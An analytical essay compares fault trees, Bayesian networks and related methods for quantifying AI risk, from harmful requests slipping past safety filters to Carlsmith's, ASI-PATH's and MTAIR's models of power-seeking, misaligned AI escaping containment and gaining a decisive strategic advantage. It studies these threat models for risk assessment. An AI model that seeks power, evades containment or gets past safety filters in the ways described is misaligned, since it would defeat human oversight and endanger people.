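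Both kinds of network usually assume fixed transition rules, which is hard to defend for AI. Suppose a new model helps attackers enough to raise the monthly probability of an incident under strong safeguards from 5% to 10%. If the other rules stay the same, the long-run probability of an incident rises from 11.6% to 14.3%, but the network will still give 11.6% until someone updates the table. Scutari describes networks with change-points, at which the numbers or even the arrows can change. These networks need enough data from before and after a change to estimate both sets of rules.

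Records of software flaws suggest that such shifts are common. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) studied 4,410 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. To match the changing number of unpatched vulnerabilities, they had to divide the period into segments with separate parameters, and estimated patching capacity varied about ninefold between segments. They also found more very long delays than a constant patching rate would produce. The safeguards model has the same weakness because it also assumes a constant rate. In the model, a developer that has neglected its safeguards for two years is as likely to improve them next month as one that has neglected them for two weeks.

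### System dynamics and agent-based models

System dynamics models feedback loops directly. The modeller represents quantities as stocks, such as the number of developers with weak safeguards, and connects them by flows whose rates can depend on the stocks. If 1,000 developers all start with weak safeguards, the rules above would move 240 to strong safeguards after the first month and give 200, 164 and 143 incidents in the first three months, the same averages as in the network. System dynamics has an advantage over the network when rates depend on totals, for instance if attackers become more active as the number of weak targets grows. But a basic system dynamics model produces a single path for each set of assumptions, so an investigator cannot use it directly to find the probability that a particular developer's safeguards were weak.

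The queueing model of Yun and colleagues is closely related but probabilistic. Newly found vulnerabilities join a backlog and leave it when defenders patch them or attackers exploit them. A larger backlog gives attackers more targets and spreads defenders' effort more thinly, so its growth can be self-reinforcing. Yun and colleagues call existing Bayesian networks for cyber risk "snapshot models of risk" because those networks describe one moment. That criticism fits static networks better than dynamic ones, which Yun and colleagues mention but regard as limited to particular environments.

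In one illustration, AI quadruples the rates of new vulnerabilities, attacks and patching. Successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time, but the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stays the same because four times as many arrive. If AI sped up only the attacks and the patching, defenders could patch up to 10 vulnerabilities per unit of time with only 5 arriving, so the backlog would almost disappear and exploits would fall well below 2.06.

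If only the defenders lack AI, exploits rise to 13.23. The increase is plausible, but the figure is too low to keep the backlog steady. With 20 vulnerabilities arriving per unit of time and defenders able to patch only 2.5, attackers would have to exploit at least 17.5.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the number of attackers targeting each vulnerability as rising and falling until someone patches it. In this model, speeding up attackers and defenders equally can shift the bottleneck in the defence and make the expected number of exploits grow without limit. A static network with one node for attack capability and one for defence capability could easily miss this, because the balance between the two would look unchanged.

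Agent-based models are more detailed. The modeller gives each simulated attacker and defender rules of behaviour, then runs the simulation many times. One attacker might change targets after two failures, while another copies whichever method worked last week. This suits situations in which people learn from each other, but someone has to justify the rules, and different sets of rules may reproduce the same past incidents. Analysts can use the simulation to estimate transition probabilities for a dynamic network, then use the network to answer questions about causes and evidence.

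### Attackers and defenders who adapt

The main proposals for Bayesian networks in AI risk assessment have so far dealt with adaptation mostly by revising the model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for instance, estimates expected annual losses at a given level of AI capability. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues favour Bayesian networks partly because they consider fault trees too static for monitoring adaptive AI systems. Their sample network for phishing includes both the AI's command of language and the target's email filters, and its output is the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. This network also describes a single moment. The "ongoing feedback loop" they describe happens outside the graph, when analysts update the network with new evaluation results.

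Updating a network with new evidence may not be enough when attackers adapt. Suppose a filter missed 90 of the first 900 harmful requests and then, after attackers changed their methods, 30 of the next 100. Pooling all 1,000 requests to estimate one fixed miss rate gives 12%, although the current rate is closer to 30%. The January paper partly addresses this by calling for regular reviews of the network's structure as well as its numbers. It also stresses that defences must keep changing, since older machine-learning detectors have become less effective against phishing because they cannot adapt.

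Jackson and colleagues are more explicit about the limits in their September workshop paper. They note that standard Bayesian networks cannot directly represent feedback loops, and that most current risk models show a likely attack against an assumed defence. But attackers and defenders respond to each other, both during an attack, which may last for weeks, and from month to month as their general practices change. Jackson and colleagues therefore doubt that one representative attack can cover even a year of risk.

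According to the workshop paper, adding time steps, rules for how defenders respond, or explicit feedback is technically feasible but likely to introduce many parameters and much uncertainty. Its alternatives are agent-based modelling or a static network that is replaced often. Participants generally thought that a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack should prompt a revision, even if none was scheduled. They also worried that the people who build risk models and evaluate AI systems have too few resources to keep pace.

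## The case for keeping trees

Fault trees are easier to fill in and check than Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network can represent more, but someone has to supply the additional numbers and someone else has to check them. Small additions to a tree can also deal with many of the shared causes that a plain tree leaves out.

### What a reviewer can check

A minimal cut set is a short claim that if certain events all happen, so does the harm. One person can check it without any probabilities, by assuming the events happened and following the gates upwards. The computer with three memory units that Ruijters and Stoelinga describe also has two processors and a single power supply. Failure of the power supply alone and failure of both processors add two minimal cut sets to the four for the bus and the memory units, so the second processor is no help if the power supply fails. An engineer who has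 never drawn a fault tree could confirm or dispute each of the six sets.

The power supply is also a shared cause, and a standard tree easily handles it as a repeated event under both processors. Theft of an AI model could enter a tree the same way, as a single event that removes both filters. Standard trees therefore have trouble only with shared causes that make failures more likely without making them certain.

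In a standard fault tree, an additional failure never makes the system work again, so a correct cut set stays correct whatever else fails. This is not guaranteed in a Bayesian network with probabilistic gates, where the probability of harm after two failures could depend on the state of a third variable.

Checking a list of cut sets does not reveal the ones that are missing. A reviewer could agree that two missed detections cause harm and never think of theft. A few failures also seldom make harm from AI certain, since an attacker who gets a dangerous answer may still be unable to use it. The analyst therefore has to add a basic event such as "the attacker succeeds", and much of the uncertainty ends up in that event's probability.

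People who build networks also say their models are easy to read. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites ease of interpretation and clear assumptions as reasons for choosing a network. That is fair for the arrows, but the probability tables are harder to review, because a node with five two-state parents has 32 rows and each row is a separate judgement.

### Adding a shared cause with a beta factor

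Fault-tree analysts can account for unidentified shared causes with a beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that also affect its partner. They split each component's failure probability into a shared part and a separate part, then add the shared part to the tree as a new basic event that causes the top event on its own.

In the two-filter example, each filter misses 10% of harmful requests. With β = 0.272, the shared part is 2.72% and each filter's separate part is 7.28%. Adding the two cut sets gives

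0.0272 + 0.0728 × 0.0728 = 0.0325

This matches the network's 3.25%. The tree requires three numbers (two miss rates and β) instead of the network's five, and the analyst doesn't have to know what the shared cause is. A developer can estimate β by running the same 10,000 harmful requests through both filters and counting how many pass both. If each filter misses 1,000 and 325 get past both, β is about 0.27.

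Even a rough guess at β is better than leaving it out. If the developer can say only that β is between 0.1 and 0.5, the risk is between 1.8% and 5.25%. The tree without a shared cause gives 1%, which is below that entire range.

But the two models agree on only some questions. In the table below, "shared cause" means the technique T in the network and the added event in the tree. The last row covers the case where the developer installs a third filter just like the other two.

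| | Network with T | Tree with β = 0.272 |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters miss | 3.25% | 3.25% |
| G misses, if F has missed | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Shared cause present, if F has missed | 55% | 27% |
| Shared cause present, if both have missed | 93% | 84% |
| Shared cause present, if F missed and G caught the request | 37% | 0% |
| All three filters miss | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The differences arise because the added event always defeats every filter, while T only weakens them. If G catches a request that F missed, the tree therefore rules out the shared cause, whereas a developer using the network would still suspect a new technique. The tree cannot use such partial evidence, and it has nowhere to enter a report that attackers have begun to use T more often.

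The last row matters for decisions because, if a harm costs 100 units, a third filter is worth about 1.6 units per request in the network but only about 0.5 in the tree. Analysts can correct the tree by giving double and triple failures separate shares, but then they need more numbers.

Analysts who know what the shared cause is can also calculate the tree once for requests that use T and once for the rest, then average the two results, weighted by how common each kind of request is. This reproduces the network's figures exactly. The method is sensible for one or two shared conditions, but ten would require 1,024 versions of the tree.

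### Trees with dependent components

*Fault Tree analysis including component dependencies*, by Tolo and Andrews, presents a more general approach, developed at the University of Nottingham, that keeps the fault tree but changes the calculation behind it. Tolo and Andrews start from the premise that fault trees are familiar to designers, analysts and regulators, but the assumption that failures are independent is often wrong.

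The method first converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about whether each component has failed. Every route through the diagram ends in "system failed" or "system working". No two routes can both occur, so the analyst can add the probabilities of the failure routes without the double counting that affects a sum of cut set probabilities.

The analyst then puts components that affect one another into dependency groups. Each group has a table with the probability of every combination of its members' states. The table could come from a small model of that group alone, such as one of two pumps in which one works harder after the other stops. The computer calculates the probability of a route by multiplying the probabilities for the independent components by one probability from each group's table.

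Tolo and Andrews tried this on a system of ten components in two subsystems, which fails only if both subsystems do. In each subsystem, two components share a load, so the failure of one puts more strain on the other. Two components in different subsystems are also linked, as they might be by a common maintenance schedule. The diagram has 45 failure routes, and the system fails with probability 0.0109.

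Their tables also let the reader calculate how much the dependencies contribute. If all ten components failed independently at the same individual rates, the probability would be about 0.0092. Accounting for the two load-sharing pairs raises it to 0.0120. Including the third group lowers it to 0.0109, because its two members fail together less often than they would by chance. Ignoring the dependencies would have made the estimate about 15% too low, a small error compared with the one in the filter example.

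The method also allows some updating. The probability of system failure rises to 0.026 if one component of the first pair has failed, and falls to 0.0017 if that component is working. Both figures include the effect of this evidence on the probability that the other component in the pair has failed.

Tolo and Andrews consider Bayesian networks unsuited to industrial use because of how they handle causality and how much computation they require. The complaint about causality is weak, since analysts usually draw a network's arrows from cause to effect. Large networks can require too much computation, but so can Tolo and Andrews' method, because the work grows with the number of failure routes. They suggest dropping very improbable routes and counting them, which gives an upper limit on the error. If an analyst drops a million routes, each with a probability below 10⁻¹², the total error is less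 than one in a million.

The size of the groups is a more serious difficulty for AI. A group of n two-state components needs 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities, so the method works best if dependencies are local. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. If one underlying capability affects all ten steps of an attack, the steps form a single group whose table needs 1,023 probabilities. A network with a two-state node for capability and an arrow to each step needs 21 if the steps are otherwise independent.

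### Forecasts from simple and complex structures

Forecasting research offers some evidence on whether people find simple structures easier to fill in. The closest example for AI risk is *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). A conditional tree branches on the answers to a few forecasting questions, and each branch ends with a probability for some final outcome. These trees have no AND or OR gates, and the paper describes them as simplified Bayesian networks, so the study bears only indirectly on fault trees.

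Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records). They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. They then asked for earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change this estimate. The interviews produced 75 yes-or-no questions with clear criteria for the answers.

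Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. From these estimates, the researchers calculated the value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects learning whether the event happens to shift their estimate of the risk. An event that would double someone's estimate provides little information value if that person thinks it almost impossible. The researchers expressed the results as a percentage of the maximum possible value.

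Of the 13 interview questions tested, nine scored higher for informativeness than all ten of the AI questions with the most forecasters on two public platforms. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%, and the best platform question scored 0.28%. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

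The study shows the ninefold gain only for interviews, because it had no group that built full networks. Platform users also choose questions for many reasons other than relevance to extinction. Even these simple structures took a lot of work, which McCaslin and colleagues call the method's main limitation. They recommend asking fewer questions per interview in future.

The experts' own tree also shows a weakness of collecting numbers one branch at a time. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter that describes the diagram, the experts gave a 37% chance that by 2030 AI systems would deprive many people of basic rights or services. The probability of extinction was 31.6% if this happened and 14.3% if it did not. Together these figures imply an overall risk of

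0.37 × 31.6% + 0.63 × 14.3% = 20.7%

The experts' average estimate was 17%, but an analyst who entered the branch figures in a network would get 20.7% and have to decide which estimate to believe. The mismatch comes from combining averages when different experts answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, has warned against reading much into any single number, because only four to six experts forecast on each node.

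Gruetzemacher (2022) compared conditional trees with full networks for use in forecasting tournaments. According to the summary in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, trees are simpler and networks represent dependencies more fully. Gruetzemacher's workflow uses both. It starts with a network of events that might lead to extinction and removes the least relevant events. It then picks out short chains of pivotal events, such as US-China cooperation followed by a solution to AI alignment, to serve as conditional trees. Finally, it expands the most useful chain into a new network that includes background conditions such as US-China trade.

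Martin (2026) ran a larger test in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, using 694,442 forecasts that 9,480 people had made on 303 questions in an earlier tournament. The networks predicted each question's outcome from up to four facts about a forecast, including its value and its distance from the consensus. Martin compared them with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and with a weighted average of the forecasts that was adjusted to be more confident.

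The score was the chance that a method would rank a randomly chosen case in which the event happened above one in which it did not. The weighted average scored 0.985, the best network 0.940 and the best regression 0.839. Networks with three or four predictors did slightly worse than the best network with two.

Martin also found that networks with arrows between the predictors did no better than networks without them, and the two kinds never differed by more than 0.001. This may only reflect how the networks work, in which case it is not strong evidence for simplicity. If every predictor is a parent of the outcome, the outcome's table has a row for each combination of predictors, so once all the predictors are known, arrows between them cannot change the forecast.

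The success of the weighted average is more informative because it shows that a good way of combining judgements can beat a more elaborate model built on the same data. Martin's networks lost information by sorting continuous quantities into a few categories, and an AI risk model would often have to do the same. But none of the methods was a fault tree, and none represented how an event comes about.

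### Complexity when data are thin

Jackson and colleagues report that participants in the 2026 workshop raised the same concern about AI risk models, doubting that current data justify more complex ones. The evidence is often sparse or biased, and experts may not be able to make up for it. A detailed model can then look more accurate than it is, while its results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. A simpler model may give steadier results and be easier to understand.

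The number of possible dependencies also rises quickly. Five uncertain quantities have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities have 45. Most current models assume no correlations, which is rarely justified, according to the workshop paper. But modelling correlations can require new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

This is a good argument against adding every possible arrow, but it does not make independence a safe default. A tree that omits 45 correlations in effect sets each to zero, and in the filter example, wrongly setting just one to zero left out more than two-thirds of the risk. A better rule is to add a dependency when a plausible value for it would change the decision.

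Advocates of networks reply that scarce data is a reason to use their method. In their January paper, Jackson and colleagues argue that networks can produce meaningful results from little data by combining it with expert opinion. They propose treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a sample whose size reflects the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert thinks that a filter misses 10% of requests, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 20 observations, two of them misses. If tests then find 30 misses in 100 requests, the combined estimate is 32 out of 120, or about 27%.

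The procedure is sound, but an analyst can also apply it to a basic event in a fault tree. The network's advantage is that evidence about one variable also changes the estimates for related variables, which helps only if the links between them are roughly right. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be enough data to draw meaningful conclusions about risk thresholds from a complex network. They expect early work to use small or medium-sized networks for narrow questions.

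The two sides are therefore fairly close. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says that trees show causes transparently and need only simple arithmetic, but handle shared causes, feedback and uncertain inputs less well. It uses a Bayesian network for the overall calculation and keeps pieces of fault trees and event trees inside the network. For the two filters, this approach would keep the AND gate unchanged and add one node for T above the filters.

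## The case for mapping whole pathways to transformative AI risk

The trees and networks described above each cover a narrow harm, such as a request that slips past two filters. Some analysts want a single diagram of all the main routes from today's research to a catastrophe caused by transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They argue that people who disagree about the overall risk often disagree about only a few steps, and that the diagram can show which ones. There is no record of such catastrophes, so the diagram's arrows and numbers must come from argument and expert opinion.

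### A chain of six premises

The simplest model of this kind is a list of premises. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. He divides the route from such systems to disaster by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

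| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This scales up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
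| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

This is one path through an event tree, so the multiplication is valid even if the premises depend strongly on one another. Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities had changed.

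The list makes it easy to substitute other figures. Someone who is now certain of the first premise and keeps Carlsmith's estimates for the other five gets 7.9%. When Carlsmith entered his own low and high estimates, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

He also warns that such a product can mislead in three ways. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The 40% for premise 5, for example, should be the probability given that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The number of premises can also affect the answer. A forecaster who won't go above 90% on any premise cannot get more than 53% from six, however strong the case. Catastrophe could also occur even if some premises are false, so the product is a lower limit on its probability.

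As a partial check, Carlsmith reworked the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He doubts that this removes much bias, because he was already used to the longer version.

The chain also leaves out why premises tend to be true together. Carlsmith expects competition between developers to encourage risky deployment, which bears on premise 4, and to put cautious developers at a disadvantage when they try to correct failures, which bears on premise 5. The chain can reflect competition only in the percentages assigned to these two premises, but a network could give it its own node, so an analyst could ask what would happen if governments reduced it.

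### ASI-PATH: a fault tree with interventions

An earlier model, Barrett and Baum's Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model (ASI-PATH), could already include interventions. It covers scenarios in which people build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.

The top event is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. An AND gate below it joins two events: the superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world, and it acts unsafely. Each of these has three conditions beneath it, so a catastrophe requires all six:

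- Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence.
- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Further layers break down several of these conditions. For example, a seed AI could have a new design or emulate a whole human brain. Emulation has its own AND gate, because somebody would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and run the simulation.

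Barrett and Baum then add five interventions as the decision nodes of an influence diagram: boards that review risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. Arrows run from each intervention to the lowest-level events it might affect. The review boards have a separate arrow to each type of seed AI project because they might be good at spotting a large, dedicated project but bad at spotting an AI that emerged from existing computer networks.

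The most unusual feature of Barrett and Baum's fault tree is a gate labelled "AND/OR?". They list four kinds of measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during self-improvement, and a catch-all for anything else. They did not know whether one of these would be enough or whether developers would need all four. Suppose each measure fails half the time, independently of the others. The probability that safety fails is then 6.25% if one working measure is enough and 93.75% if all four are necessary. In this example, the choice of gate matters far more than a modest error in the failure rates. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each possible gate a probability, as one would for any other uncertain quantity.

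They put no other numbers in the model. Many of the quantities were highly uncertain, and they judged that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They saw this as a reason to quantify carefully rather than give up on quantification, and described the model as version 1.0.

A reader can check the logic even without numbers, and Barrett and Baum's description of containment has a mistake. They first write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the measures for containing a superintelligence fail. They then restate this as requiring both that the AI become superintelligent and that nobody contain it. If each defence independently fails half the time, the first version gives a 75% chance of failure and the second gives 25%. The second makes more sense, since an AI that became superintelligent but stayed confined would not dominate anyone.

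### MTAIR: a map of the disagreements

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much larger model, which a team had begun to publish in 2021. They started from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk, then added to it from the literature and from conversations with experts. The team wanted people with opposing views to each be able to find their position in the diagram, whereas Barrett and Baum had diagrammed one kind of catastrophe.

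The team built it in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating influence diagrams. The diagram has several types of node:

- **Variables** are hypotheses, points of disagreement or other uncertain quantities.
- **Modules** are boxes with their own diagrams inside, on subjects such as hardware progress or how fast AI will improve.
- **Logic nodes** are small squares that stand for AND, OR or NOT.
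- **Aliases** are copies of a node, which let it appear in several modules without long arrows between them.

The diagram's colours roughly indicate what each node represents. Hypotheses and debated propositions are blue, research agendas are green and catastrophes are red, according to *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a page by the maker of the Analytica software. A decision node at the top represents the choice of which research to fund.

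One path through the diagram starts with whether advanced AI will be agentive, meaning that it pursues goals of its own. If it is, instrumental convergence is more likely to apply. This is the argument that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to acquire resources and influence. The next node is therefore whether the AI seeks influence over people. An AI that does is more likely to use an opportunity to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The path ends at an AND condition for "catastrophically misaligned" AI, which requires that the leading project achieves that advantage and is misaligned.

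Other arrows in the diagram lead to the same outcome. An agentive AI might try to modify itself or design successors, and if it succeeded, AI progress could become very fast. People would then have less time to notice and correct a misaligned system, and the leading project would gain a larger advantage over its rivals. Fast progress is therefore a common cause of both halves of the final AND condition.

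An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose fast progress has a probability of 30%. With it, the leading project is misaligned with probability 60% and gains a decisive advantage with probability 50%. Without it, the figures are 20% and 10%. If misalignment and advantage are otherwise independent, the probability of both is

0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.104

Overall, the probability of misalignment is 32% and the probability of a decisive advantage is 22%. Multiplying them would give only 7%. A forecaster using a two-step chain could get the right answer, about 10%, by estimating the probability of a decisive advantage given misalignment at 32.5%, but the diagram gives her a reason to choose 32.5% rather than 22%.

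Some modules outline a calculation. One covers whether a project could come to dominate simply by outgrowing everyone else, which the team takes to mean producing more than half of the world's output. The module compares how long this would take with how long the project can expect to stay ahead. If a project started with 1% of world output and doubled every month while the rest of the economy did not grow, it would pass half in just under seven months, so it would need a lead of about that length. The team treats this as the hardest route, since leaders have often taken over countries by political manipulation with few resources of their own.

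The map also covers routes that Carlsmith's chain omits. A project's leaders might deliberately use an obedient AI to cause a catastrophe. People might also gradually lose control to many AI systems, with no single project in charge. In one version of this gradual route, every system does what its owner wants, but competition between the owners destroys most of what people value.

#### What the arrows mean

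The MTAIR team states that its diagram is not strictly a causal model. An arrow from A to B means that information about A changes the estimate for B, even if A doesn't cause B. For example, one module uses evidence from human evolution to estimate how quickly AI might improve. The evolution of the human brain will not cause a future AI system to improve, but it may be evidence about how hard it is to increase intelligence. Such arrows are suitable for forecasting but can't by themselves predict what an intervention would do, which is a drawback in a model intended partly to compare research agendas.

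#### The missing numbers

The team planned to turn the map into a quantitative model by asking experts for probabilities and their views on how the variables relate. The software would then sample repeatedly from the experts' distributions and report how often each outcome occurred. Users could choose a weighted average of the experts, a subset of them, or their own figures. The finished model was supposed to estimate when advanced AI would arrive, how likely each catastrophe was, and how much a given line of research would help.

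The published work stopped well short of this. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* describes an initial version of the software that can accept probabilities, and Analytica describes quantification of selected parts as a second phase, then under way. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* credits the team with more, saying it collected estimates through structured interviews and tested which ones mattered most, but the project's own summary claims only the map and the software. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* also estimates that formalising one argument takes 200 to 400 expert-hours, based on reports from the team and the complexity of the models. This helps to explain the slow progress.

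One demonstration in Analytica did include numbers, using Carlsmith's six premises as an "inside view", a forecast from the details of the case. It then used a weighting scheme to combine the result with "outside views", such as how often earlier technologies had transformed society, into one overall probability. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports feedback on a later model built on Carlsmith's terms. Several people wanted to split its third proposition in two, one for how likely developers are to build misaligned systems and one for how hard it is to build aligned ones. They also felt that existing forecasts for human-level AI did not transfer easily to Carlsmith's narrower class of planning, strategically aware systems. Both comments concern how the nodes are defined, so changing the percentages would not address them.

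### Pilditch's network for misaligned AI

Pilditch, who specialises in modelling complex inference and does not claim expertise in AI, completed a model of a smaller problem. His Bayesian network has eleven yes-or-no variables that lead to a catastrophe caused by a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI). He organised them around whether the AGI would have the means, the motive and the opportunity, much as a court would approach a murder case. He also asked whether anyone builds an AGI and whether people have an incentive to help it.

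Five of the variables have no parents, and Pilditch gave these the following probabilities for 2070:

| Variable | Probability in 2070 |
|---|---|
| Building an AGI is feasible and affordable | 65% |
| A viable design exists | 65% |
| Its users can no longer understand its full capabilities | 50% |
| Its users do not understand the system they put it into | 40% |
| That system gives it enough "levers" to cause a catastrophe | 20% |

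Each figure changes from year to year and has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points in 2070. For every year, a program ran the network 10,000 times, drawing inputs at random from these distributions. The probability of catastrophe was 1.68% (±1.25 points) by 2070 and 6.53% (±4.32 points) by 2100. If an AGI exists, the figures rise to 5.32% and 11.22%. Together, these results imply a probability of about 32% that an AGI exists by 2070 and about 58% by 2100.

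Pilditch's estimate for 2070 is about a third of Carlsmith's 5%, and part of the gap seems to come from a mistake in the inputs. Carlsmith's 65% is the probability that the relevant systems will be both possible and affordable. Pilditch split this into two variables and gave each 65%. If an AGI needs both and the two are independent, the probability of having both is only 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%. This alone would reduce the final estimate by about a third. When an analyst splits a premise, the probabilities of the parts should multiply to the original figure unless there is a reason to change it.

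Pilditch argues that a chain such as Carlsmith's is prone to error because it assumes that each event has a single cause. His own small example does not support this. He first supposes that an AGI is feasible with probability 30% and that somebody builds it 80% of the time if it is, which gives 24%. He then adds a second cause, whether people have an incentive to build it, with probability 60%. If an AGI is feasible, somebody builds it 90% of the time with the incentive and 5% without. The answer falls to 17%, and he treats the difference as an error in the chain. But the new figures imply that somebody builds a feasible AGI only 56% of the time:

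0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.56

The chain also gives 17% if 56% replaces 80%. The answer changed because the second set of estimates put a lower probability on construction, not because a node was added. The better argument for the network is that a forecaster who has to consider incentives separately may realise that 80% was too high, and another forecaster can see where the two of them disagree.

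### AMTAIR: extracting networks from text

If formalising a single argument by hand takes hundreds of hours, nobody can keep up with the literature. Meyer's (2025) thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to formalise an argument in minutes.

The extraction has two stages. In the first, a language model lists the variables in the text and identifies which influence which. It writes the result as an indented outline, with each cause below its effect. A person can correct this outline before the program adds any probabilities. In the second stage, the program generates a question for every probability the network needs, and a language model answers from the text where it can. The program then checks that the graph has no cycles, builds the network and displays it as an interactive diagram.

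The first test used three sentences about a lawn: rain wets the grass, a sprinkler also wets it, and people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. The system drew the right arrows, but the text contained no numbers, so the system supplied them all. It gave rain a probability of 20% and turned "usually don't" into a 1% chance that the sprinkler runs in the rain.

The results in *AMTAIR*, the chapter on the system's design, also contain an error. The sprinkler runs 1% of the time when it rains and 40% of the time when it doesn't, which gives an overall probability of

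0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.322

The chapter lists the probability of wet grass as 0.322 and that of the sprinkler being on as 0.448. These figures appear to be swapped, but even after switching them, the probability of wet grass should be 0.453, not 0.448. The lower figure would be right if grass never got wet without rain or a sprinkler, but the extracted table gives a 1% chance that it does.

The chapter presents this test as a success because every distribution sums to one, but the wrong distributions do too, since 0.322 and 0.678 sum to one whichever variable they belong to. A better check would be to recalculate each overall probability from the tables and compare it with the stored value. The mistake would not affect calculations that use only the tables, but it would mislead anyone who read the stored figure.

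Carlsmith's report was the harder test. AMTAIR turned it into a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows, in six levels. If every node has two states, the network needs at least 59 probabilities, and Carlsmith's main argument gives six. Most of the rest must therefore have come from the language model or a default rule, unless the model could infer them from his wording.

When a probability is missing, AMTAIR assumes as little as possible, which means 50% for a two-state variable with no other information. Such estimates can be far too high for rare events, though the chapter calls them conservative. Suppose the text gives a 5% probability that humanity loses power and a 95% probability that this would be catastrophic, but does not mention catastrophe by any other route. Assuming a 50% chance of catastrophe if humanity keeps power would give an overall risk of 52%.

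Carlsmith also expects serious incidents to lead to recalls, new laws and better safety practices, which would change the conditions for later systems. The format cannot represent this feedback loop. Under its instructions, the language model must note such loops but represent them without cycles, so it has to cut or flatten them. *AMTAIR* also acknowledges that repeated runs on the same text may produce slightly different structures.

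#### Carlsmith's figures, restated

The thesis's background chapter shows how easily an argument can change during formalisation, even when the source gives its numbers plainly. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists six premises as Carlsmith's, citing MTAIR for them. Neither the wording nor most of the figures match his report:

| | Carlsmith's report | *Context and Theoretical Foundations* |
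|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevant systems possible and affordable by 2070: 65% | Transformative AI this century: 80% |
| 2 | Strong incentives to build them: 80% | AI systems pursue objectives in the world: 95% |
| 3 | Safe versions much harder to build: 40% | Systems have incentives to seek power: 40% |
| 4 | Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage: 65% | Capable enough to be an existential threat: 65% |
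| 5 | Humanity permanently loses power: 40% | Misaligned despite safety efforts: 50% |
| 6 | This is an existential catastrophe: 95% | Misaligned power-seeking has catastrophic outcomes: 65% |
| Product | 5.1% | 6.4% |

The chapter nevertheless gives the total as 5%, which is Carlsmith's answer and not the product of the figures beside it. The difference of 1.4 points is small compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate, but the changes in meaning are more serious. The second list extends the deadline by thirty years and drops the premise about the incentives to build such systems, so it has no step that a policy aimed at those incentives could change.

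A sample network in the same chapter has a larger inconsistency. It gives catastrophe a probability of 5%, but it also gives a 20% chance of losing human control, a 95% chance of catastrophe if that happens and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't, which together imply 19%.

Meyer rightly describes extraction as imperfect and its validation as preliminary. Its speed is still useful for a first draft, if someone compares the draft with the original text and recalculates the totals. An analyst could also extract the same paper several times and look for places where the structures differ, because the author may have been unclear there.

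### Whether a map is useful without numbers

Barrett and Baum argue that ASI-PATH can help people communicate and choose actions before anyone quantifies it. Jackson and colleagues likewise argue that building a risk model clarifies assumptions, reveals gaps in the evidence and identifies bottlenecks, even if nobody completes the calculation. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends network diagrams to make complex risks easier for researchers and decision-makers to follow. None of them reports testing whether people make better decisions with such a map than with the same arguments in prose.

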